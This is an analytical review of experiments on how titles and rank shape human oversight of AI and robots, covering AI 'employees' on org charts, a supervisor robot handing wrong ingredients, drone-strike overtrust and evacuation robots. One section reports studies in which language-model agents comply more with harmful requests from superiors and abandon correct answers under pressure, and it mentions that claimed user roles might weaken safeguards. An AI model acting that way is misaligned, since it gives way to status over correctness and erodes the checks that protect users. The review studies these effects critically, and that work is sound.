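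The practice is already fairly common. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate in 31 per cent of cases. An executive at a logistics company described its agent as "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with performance targets like those of any other team member.

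About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and the analysis includes the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the introduction attributed them to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. ALEX-3 and Alex both reported to the manager, so the experiment raised the AI from a tool to a subordinate but never placed it above anyone.

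(The March 2026 draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, which must be a slip. The trial's registration, Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, gives 9 to 16 January 2026, and the university's ethics exemption dates from December 2025.)

The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines *precision*, the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, with *recall*, the share of the real errors that the manager flags:

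F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A manager who flags 12 passages and catches 8 of 20 errors has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.50. Flagging everything would raise recall but sharply lower precision.

Managers could also ask for somebody else to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

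Across the whole sample, the label did not significantly affect any of the main outcomes. The F1 score was 0.3 percentage points lower for ALEX-3 than for the AI tool, with a standard error of 1.9, so an average loss of more than about four points is unlikely. Most managers seem to have reviewed the documents similarly, regardless of who was said to have written them.

The results differed for managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts. The table gives these managers' average under the AI-tool label and the change, in percentage points, when the documents came from ALEX-3 or Alex instead. The last column gives the change for ALEX-3 in the other organisations.

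| Measure | AI tool, agents on chart | ALEX-3, agents on chart | Alex, agents on chart | ALEX-3, no agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 44 | −7 | +5 | +2 |
| Recall | 37 | −7 | +5 | +2 |
| Asked for further review at a stake | 50 | +22 | −14 | −3 |
| Accountability: the manager | 51 | −9 | +6 | +1 |
| Accountability: the AI system | 19 | +8 | −20 | +2 |
| Accountability: the team | 21 | +3 | +7 | −4 |

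In relative terms, the F1 score fell by 16 per cent and requests for further review rose by 44 per cent. In a line that ISPR quotes, Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees are "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates".

The paper explains this using Aghion and Tirole. The manager keeps the formal authority to approve the documents, but an "employee" label may make her less willing to inform herself about them, which passes real authority to whoever wrote the draft. If the author is human, she can pass on some of the accountability as well. An AI cannot lose a bonus or its job, so managers are assigning points to something that will never have to answer for the error. The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge". One manager told them about an agent named Kevin at the manager's organisation. Krass reports in *Adding AI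 to the Org Chart?* how people there talk about errors: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

A newer version appeared in July 2026. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the new subtitle is "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", where the March draft had "Oversight and Accountability". The article reports the same 16 per cent fall among the same 23 per cent of managers.

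### How far to trust the subgroup

Accounts written for managers often omit that the effect applies only to a subgroup. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their Harvard Business Review article, reports an 18 per cent fall in errors found from a study of more than 1,200 managers, but does not mention that the figure applies to fewer than a quarter of them. *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the effect as general, and adds that people with an AI employee became more worried about being replaced. In the March draft, however, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. Managers did feel less secure where leaders described AI as a teammate, but this is a correlation from the survey.

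The subgroup is also small. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The right test is whether the label affected them differently from the other managers. The difference in requests for further review is hard to attribute to chance (*p* is about .004). The difference in F1 score is less certain (about .03), and the differences in the accountability of the manager and of the AI miss the usual threshold (about .06 and .07). The evidence is therefore weakest for the shift in responsibility that is supposed to explain the other effects.

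Anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that reacts strongly. The March draft also divides the managers by how often they use AI, whether they work in technology and how large their company is, and none of these divisions produces the same pattern. The researchers call the division by charts their main one. But the public part of the registration does not mention it, and the analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

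Even if the subgroup effect is real, the charts may not cause it. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the label did change how managers in these organisations behaved. But the researchers could not randomly assign which organisations listed AI agents on their charts. The organisations that did were larger and keener on AI, and their respondents were more often middle managers and less often executives. The researchers believe that a chart makes the idea of an AI employee credible. The effect could also arise because managers in these organisations had worked with AI agents that made few errors, or were used to somebody else checking everything. In either case, removing the agents from the chart would not help.

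The introductions differed in more than rank, too. Managers in the AI-tool group read that they had drafted the budget themselves with a tool they had "recently started using". The AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted it and had been on their team for six months. People naturally feel more accountable for their own draft than for someone else's, and six months with no mention of trouble is a reason to expect good work. In a cleaner comparison, both groups would read that the AI had drafted the budget by itself and had been in use for the same length of time, and only its label, tool or employee, would differ.

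The experiment also doesn't show that the shift in responsibility caused the drop in checking. Managers assigned accountability after the review, so those who knew they had done a poor job had a motive to put more of it on the AI. Results from companies with up to 1,000 employees suggest that responsibility can shift without a drop in checking. In those companies, the AI-employee label moved between five and six points of accountability from the manager to the AI, but managers caught as many errors and asked for no more reviews. Perhaps the shift was too small to take many of them below the threshold for checking.

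Wiles gives both explanations in her comments to HCAMag. She describes managers who feel that "it's already not my job", which lowers *s* in the inequality. She also says they assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee, which lowers *f*. Companies would need a different remedy for each, because a manager who feels unaccountable needs a reason to care about errors, while one who expects good work needs to see how often the AI is wrong.

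### Passing the buck, or asking for help

Wiles and her co-author Matthew Kropp see the extra requests for review as a way of passing responsibility to someone else. But managers who have caught few errors ought to ask for help, and they were rewarded with tickets for doing so. In organisations with agents on their charts, managers made the right choice by this standard about 17 percentage points more often when the author was ALEX-3 than when it was an AI tool. The managers therefore do not seem to have trusted ALEX-3 blindly, although the difference is partly automatic, since a manager who overlooks more errors is more often right to want a second reader.

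Whether the second reader makes up for the first can be estimated roughly. If the manager catches a share *D* of the errors, requests a review with probability *v*, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of what remains, then together they catch

*D* + (1 − *D*)*vr*.

With an AI tool, managers caught 37 per cent of errors (*D* = 0.37) and sent 50 per cent of documents for further review (*v* = 0.50). With ALEX-3, they caught about 30 per cent and sent about 72 per cent. If the reviewer is as good at catching errors as a manager who reads a tool's draft (*r* = 0.37), the manager and reviewer together would catch 49 per cent in both cases. The documents would be equally accurate, but the ALEX-3 label would lead to 22 more reviews for every 100 managers.

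That assumes the second reader is as attentive as the first. The circuit-board experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people who checked after a reliable partner missed more. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the remaining errors, the total is 43 per cent for the tool and 40 per cent for ALEX-3. The reviewer may also assume that the manager has already been careful, while the manager relies on the reviewer.

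### Naming a responsible person

Wiles and colleagues mainly advise companies to give each agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles told HCAMag. They also recommend minimum standards of review for important decisions, and escalation that adds to the manager's own checking instead of replacing it. Kropp told Fortune that an AI cannot be accountable because it is just software, but that companies may still put it on their organization charts if they manage the effect on everyone else.

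Three of the paper's four authors, including Kropp, work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. The group could earn money either from redesigning companies' lines of accountability or from helping them introduce AI employees, so it is not obvious which result would have suited it better. This commercial interest is a reason to want the data and analysis plan published, particularly because the group's summary left out the subgroup.

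The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because no participant was told they would personally answer for an error. Managers with an AI employee already had something close to ownership, since ALEX-3 was their direct report and they had to sign off its work. Yet in organisations with agents on their charts, these managers assigned themselves only about 42 of the 100 points, so naming a manager above the agent on a chart is evidently not enough.

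Ownership should increase checking if it raises *s*, which it can do only if the owner expects somebody to look into errors and ask about them. The paper cites research finding that people scrutinised information more carefully when they expected others to evaluate their judgement. An owner also needs time to check. Someone who answers for thirty agents but can inspect the work of only three has formal authority over all of them and real authority over very few. Making that person responsible would settle whom to blame for errors, but the errors would still get through.

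Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. He expects this to clarify what the agents contribute and make adoption easier. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, however, the employee label did not make managers keener to adopt AI. Fuller also wants explicit accountability and humans to remain responsible for oversight, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the comparison with employees helps or hinders.

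An experiment could test this by separately varying the AI's label and whether managers must explain the errors they miss. Half of the managers would review a draft labeled as the work of an AI tool, and half a draft labeled as the work of an AI employee. Within each half, some would be told beforehand that they would have to explain every missed error to a senior colleague. All of them would divide accountability before starting the review, so that their performance could not influence the answer. If the employee label reduces checking by making managers feel less responsible, it should matter much less to those who expect to explain their misses. If managers check an AI employee less because they think its work is better, they should still check it less than the tool even when they expect to explain their misses.

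## Following a teammate that is wrong

Deferring to an AI teammate does harm when the AI is wrong and the person would have done better alone. If an AI employee's draft has no errors, a manager loses nothing by skimming it. Accepting the AI's recommendations more often can therefore make a team's decisions better or worse.

### What acceptance does to accuracy

If a person already agrees with the machine, accepting its advice changes nothing, so the cases that matter are disagreements. Suppose that when the two disagree, the machine is right with probability *r* and the person with probability *s*. The person accepts the machine's answer with probability *a*, regardless of who is right. The chance that the final answer is correct is then

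*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

(Both may be wrong, so *r* and *s* can add up to less than 1.) *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the same quantity in an experiment and calls it "accuracy with initial disagreement".

The table shows the accuracy that results when a rank cue, such as an extra star or a more senior title, changes how often people accept the AI's recommendations.

| Better judge | *r* | *s* | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8 |
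|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

A cue that raises acceptance of the machine's answers from 0.5 to 0.8 raises accuracy from 0.45 to 0.54 if the machine is the better judge, but lowers it to 0.36 if the person is. Accuracy also falls to 0.36 when the machine is the better judge but people accept only a fifth of its answers because it is "just an assistant". A cue that changes acceptance by Δ*a* changes accuracy by Δ*a*(*r* − *s*), where *r* is the machine's accuracy and *s* is the person's, so whether it helps depends on who is the better judge.

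Small differences in overall accuracy can make *r* and *s* very different. If an AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80 per cent correctly, with unrelated errors, they disagree on 26 per cent of the questions, and the AI is right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. If their accuracies are swapped, the AI is right in only 31 per cent. A company usually gives an AI one title for a whole job, but the same AI may be ten percentage points more accurate than its colleagues at one task and ten points less accurate at the next.

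### Telling good advice from bad

People usually have some idea of when to listen. Let *a*ᵣ be how often they accept when the machine is right, and *a*ₛ how often they accept when they were right themselves. (If both are wrong, it makes no difference.) Accuracy is then

*ra*ᵣ + *s*(1 − *a*ₛ).

People can lose accuracy by accepting wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance, or by rejecting right advice, which it calls under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also counts the two successes, switching to right advice and keeping a right answer despite wrong advice.

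A high rank can do harm even when the machine is mostly right, if it stops people from using their own judgement. With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, somebody who accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice reaches an accuracy of 0.72. If the machine's promotion makes them less critical, so that they accept 85 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice, their accuracy drops to 0.63, even though the machine is still more accurate than they are and they accept more of its right answers than before.

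Cues that carry no information about accuracy seem to raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement between these assessments did not predict whether the final advice was right, much as the stars in the aircraft game were unrelated to a teammate's error rate. Seeing the separate assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent and of wrong advice from 58.1 to 64.2 per cent. The increases came from cases where the two assessments agreed.

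Because the AI was right three times out of four, the net effect on accuracy was positive, at 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, or about 2.2 percentage points, though it was not statistically significant. If acceptance shifted by the same amounts with a worse AI, the display would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 55 per cent of the time. (These percentages cover all decisions, not just disagreements, because participants gave no answer of their own beforehand.)

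Participants in this experiment lost more by ignoring correct advice than they gained by catching errors. They overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases, partly because it gave three times as much correct advice as incorrect advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities to adopt a correct answer from the AI, and abandoned a correct answer of their own 1.7 per cent of the time. One of the strongest teams ignored too much good advice, and a weak team accepted too much bad advice.

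Neither experiment varied rank, so they show only that people often ignore a machine that is right. A low rank would presumably make people ignore it more often, but there is little direct evidence of this. The clearest case of rank leading people to reject right answers involved a high rank. Volunteers resisted Pepper's correct suggestions more when the robot was in charge.

### Random advice about whom to kill

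The data in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) fit the formula closely because participants answered both before and after hearing the machine's answer. In a simulated drone mission, they saw eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which it had been. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

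In two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, participants' first answers were right 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of the time, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Yet participants switched to its answer in 58.3 and 67.3 per cent of the disagreements. If they had switched regardless of who was right, the formula predicts that accuracy would have fallen to 46 and 45 per cent. It actually fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent.

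The first of these results implies that people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Calculating from it, we find that they accepted the robot's answer in about 72 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. The larger experiment's result is puzzling because accuracy was slightly lower than indiscriminate switching would produce. Holbrook and colleagues nevertheless report that people in that experiment were also less likely to reverse a correct answer.

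Switching to the robot's answer was sensible given what the participants believed. Nobody told them whether any answer had been right, and in the larger experiment they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). The robot did say that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, but they couldn't tell from that warning how often it would be wrong.

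### Cooking with a robot supervisor

*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) varied a robot's rank, unlike Holbrook's study, where the robot had no particular rank, and had the robot make mistakes that people could see. In a mock kitchen, 39 people each followed two recipes with a robot arm that passed them the ingredients. As a supervisor, the arm announced each step and handed over the next item without being asked. As a subordinate, it said that it was still learning and would need supervision, then waited for the person to ask for each item. Either way, a screen showed the recipe. Once in each recipe, the robot handed over the wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage.

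People cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of the 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of the 35 with the subordinate (*p* < .001). Of the 15 people in the final analysis who worked with the supervisor, nine did this once each, eight of them in the first recipe.

Four of the nine did not notice the mistake. The other five pointed it out aloud but still used the ingredient. One picked up the mushroom, checked the recipe, asked "What if it is wrong?" and put the mushroom in the pot.

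Avoiding a machine's mistake therefore takes two steps, which can be written as

*a*ₛ = 1 − *nv*,

where *n* is the chance that the person notices the mistake and *v* is the chance that they overrule the machine once they have noticed. In the first recipe, 3 of the 15 people with a supervisor cooked the wrong ingredient without noticing. If the other 12 all noticed, *n* was 0.8. Five of those 12 went ahead anyway, so *v* was about 0.58, and *a*ₛ was 0.53. Even with perfect attention, about four in ten would still have cooked the wrong thing. The blind compliance that Wang and colleagues reported in coding teams is mainly a problem of *n*, since people who wave code through never see the bug.

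Rank had a large effect on the cooks but no detectable effect on the students in the parts depot. This may be because the cooks had to choose between the robot's ingredient and the one on the screen, while the students faced no such choice.

Karli and colleagues conclude that the wish to obey authority overrode these five people's own thinking, but the set-up allows other explanations. A person with the subordinate robot had just said "sausage" aloud, which made a mushroom easy to notice as a mistake, and could ask again. A person with the supervisor could not reach the ingredients and had no agreed phrase for requesting a replacement. Because no real food was being cooked, using the mushroom may have seemed the easiest way to carry on. The researchers also acknowledge that they mixed rank with expertise, because the subordinate admitted to being a learner while the supervisor seemed to know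 the recipe.

The analysis left out five people who had worked with the supervisor but did not rate it as one. Excluding people for not noticing a manipulation can exaggerate its effect. But even if none of the five had used a wrong ingredient, the result would be 9 of 20 people against none of 18, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Much greater trust does not explain why people followed the supervisor. After the first recipe, they rated their trust in it at 63 out of 100, compared with 58 for the subordinate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

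In the second recipe, the robot tried to repair people's trust. Three seconds after the mistake, it said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake", and then either promised to do better next time or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour. Trust rose by 9.2 points after the promise and 4.5 after the explanation (*p* = .020). It also rose more for the supervisor robot (9.9 points) than for the subordinate robot (3.8). Every robot in the second recipe tried to repair trust, so part of the rise may reflect growing familiarity, but that would not explain why the promise worked better.

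This extra trust was unwarranted, because the robot made as many mistakes in the second recipe as in the first. People could at least learn from the explanation to be careful with foods of similar colour. The promise was useless because it contained no information about future errors and the robot was programmed to fail. A company that chose its software's apologies by how much trust they restored would choose the promise, even though it gives people less help in deciding when to follow a recommendation.

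### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people follow a faulty machine comes from a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). In the main experiment, a robot led 26 volunteers to a conference room and guided half of them badly on the way. Minutes later, the hallway filled with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

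Following the robot to an unfamiliar exit was not necessarily a mistake, since the robot might well have had information that the front door was unsafe. Only 13 of the 26 participants had seen the robot perform badly, so the share of people who would refuse to follow it after seeing this could still be as high as a fifth. Further trials reported in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) come closer to showing harm, as a few people followed the robot even when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

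The researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, but the researchers did not compare it with a robot of lower rank, so how much its apparent rank mattered is unknown. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment.

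Later work found that people usually follow a guide robot, but not unconditionally. In another staged physical emergency, reported in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people followed a robot towards a distant exit they did not know. The robot had earlier led them to the right room. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency that varied both the robot's record and the behaviour of other people, and measured what share of participants went with the robot when it offered to lead them to the exit.

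| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | under 12% |

In the virtual building, people were less likely to follow the robot if it had made a mistake earlier, and this effect was much larger when a crowd also contradicted the robot. People may need a second piece of evidence before they act on doubts about a machine that seems to be in charge. A robot on a screen is also easier to ignore than one in a smoky corridor, and Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, reports mixed results when his group tried to confirm virtual findings in physical experiments.

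Wagner still recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful commands. The formula supports this advice if *r* is well above *s*. A robot connected to the building's sensors may detect which stairs are on fire when a person at a desk cannot, and hesitation can be fatal. But the same manner would also make people more likely to follow a wrong direction, which is presumably why Wagner insists that nobody should deploy such robots until developers have shown that they do no harm.

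### A rank in the model's instructions

Companies often tell a language model in its written instructions that it is a junior analyst or a head of department. This role can change how the model behaves as well as how people see it, so its answers may vary with its title, whereas a robot arm hands over the same mushroom regardless of rank.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had them talk to each other. In one test, one agent tried to change the other's mind, for example about whether nuclear power is safe. In another, one agent made a request the other ought to refuse. Some requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged the outcomes and agreed with human raters in about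 80 per cent of a sample.

The table shows how often each model gave way, depending on whether the other agent was its subordinate or its superior.

| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by superior | Complied with subordinate | Complied with superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
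| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Every model gave in more often to a superior, by an average of 4.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.6 for harmful requests. The gap for harmful requests is larger than it looks because the models rarely complied with them. GPT-5 complied about 40 per cent more often when the request came from a superior. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said that the models are copying patterns in the human conversations they learned from.

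The exact sizes of the gaps deserve less weight than their direction, since the paper puts the compliance gap for Qwen 2.5 7B at 3.4 points in one table and 1.8 in another. Vijjini and colleagues also did not report how agents of equal rank persuade each other, so the gap could mean that a low rank makes a model easier to persuade, that a high rank makes it harder to persuade, or both. Larger models showed smaller gaps in persuasion, and the newer models that companies have since adopted may respond less to rank than these six.

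All the conversations in the study were between agents. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, says the results suggest that safeguards could weaken if a user merely claims to be a judge or a doctor. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. In the same article, Manjunath comments that a model deployed as a nurse or paralegal "inherits a social position", which is closer to what the experiment varied.

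If a model does give way to its human superiors, it loses some of its ability to correct them. Suppose that when the person objects, the machine abandons its own answer with probability *y*, regardless of who is right, and otherwise the person accepts it with probability *a*, as before. Accuracy becomes

*s* + (1 − *y*)*a*(*r* − *s*).

With *r* = 0.6, *s* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, accuracy is 0.45 if the machine never changes its answer. If it switches to the person's answer a fifth of the time, accuracy falls to 0.42. Someone reading only the team's final answers would not see that the person had rejected good advice, because the two agree by the end.

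Telling both the staff and the model that the AI is junior could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. The staff may check its work more carefully, as the cooks did, but the model may be quicker to abandon a correct answer when a staff member objects. A company could avoid this conflict by showing the junior title to users and leaving it out of the model's instructions.

### Remedies

The experiments by Karli and Vijjini and their colleagues each varied rank and included a possible remedy. In the kitchen, the robot stayed silent about its mistake in the first recipe and admitted it in the second. Of the 15 people with a supervisor, 8 used the wrong ingredient in the first recipe and only 1 did in the second. But everyone had already seen the robot make one mistake by then, which could have made them more careful. The remedy also requires software that can detect its own errors,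 and software that could do so within three seconds could usually avoid passing them on.

Vijjini and colleagues told the models to suppress the effects of rank. GPT-5's compliance with harmful requests fell almost to zero, at 0.2 per cent for subordinates and 0.3 for superiors. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less, to 5.3 and 6.8 per cent. Near-total refusal is desirable for harmful requests, but GPT-5 also became almost impossible for subordinates (1.6 per cent) or superiors (1.8 per cent) to persuade of anything, which is an improvement only if it was right in the first place. Superiors kept about the same relative advantage as before, so the instruction seems to have made the model harder to persuade without removing the effect of rank.

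Evidence supports other remedies, but it comes from experiments that did not vary rank. One remedy is to teach people what each agent is good at. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested a version of this with 80 people, who managed two AI agents in a simulated disaster. One agent recommended where to send food and the other where to put a generator, and each was right half of the time. Both also supplied a map of flooded and closed areas. For half of the participants the two maps always matched, and for the rest they could conflict. Within each of these groups, half received a briefing on how the agents worked and where their errors came from.

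The briefing made managers faster and more willing to accept the agents' suggestions. But when the agents' maps conflicted, managers without the briefing made better decisions on average (*p* < .01). They also checked the sources more, so the conflict may have made them more cautious, while the briefed managers thought they understood it. Only the briefed managers improved significantly over the 12 tasks, but the two groups' rates of improvement (1.03 and 0.57 points per task) are too close, given their margins of error, to show that the briefing sped up learning.

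Narayanan and Feigh conclude that the briefing did not cause blind compliance, because the share of appropriate responses stayed the same while acceptance rose. The extended formula shows why this doesn't follow. With agents that are right half of the time, the share of appropriate responses is

0.5*a*ᵣ + 0.5(1 − *a*ₛ),

where *a*ₛ now stands for acceptance of any wrong suggestion. If people accept ten points more of the right suggestions and ten points more of the wrong ones, the share does not change at all. The result is therefore just what an indiscriminate rise in acceptance would produce. A briefing should help more if it lets people predict which particular suggestions will be wrong, as the cooking robot's remark about similar colours did.

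People who must answer before they see the advice cannot overlook a disagreement. In the notation used for the kitchen, answering first raises *n*, at least for people whose own answer is right, but it may not raise *v* much. Everyone in the drone experiments answered first, and they still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who switched), so answering first may protect people only when they have good reason to be sure of their answer. The experiment with Pepper did vary rank, but everyone in it answered first, so it cannot show whether answering first weakens the effect of rank.

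A more radical approach is to never show the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human and AI judgements independently and then combining them, so the AI's title cannot sway anyone. Setting the rule for which judgement to trust still requires a good estimate of *r* and *s*.

Another version lets the AI help with parts of the problem without revealing its answer. This protects people from the AI's mistakes but gives up much of the benefit when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's top two answers did 17.4 percentage points better than people without help on questions the model had got right, but gained little on those it had got wrong. Help with subtasks did not produce this imbalance, but on the questions the model had got right, people with subtask help scored 25.1 points lower than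 those who saw the two answers, or about 8 points lower than people with no help.

None of this would have helped the five cooks who saw the mistake and said so. Airlines have long dealt with a similar problem among humans. In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was occupied with the landing gear, although other crew members had mentioned the falling fuel level. US accident investigators recommended training junior crew in assertiveness and captains in participative management. This training became part of what the industry calls crew resource management, and it aims to raise *v*, the chance that someone who has noticed a problem acts on it.

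Such training has yet to be tested with a machine in command. A third of the people in the first recipe noticed the error and went along with it, even though challenging a robot ought to be easier than challenging a captain, who can take offence or end a career. Naming a responsible human, as Wiles and colleagues recommend, might give that person a reason to object, but the objection would also need to have some effect. Airlines train captains to listen, and a supervisor robot needs an equivalent, such as a command that makes it stop and check the item against the recipe. A language model in a junior role needs instead to learn to repeat a correct warning after its superior has dismissed it.
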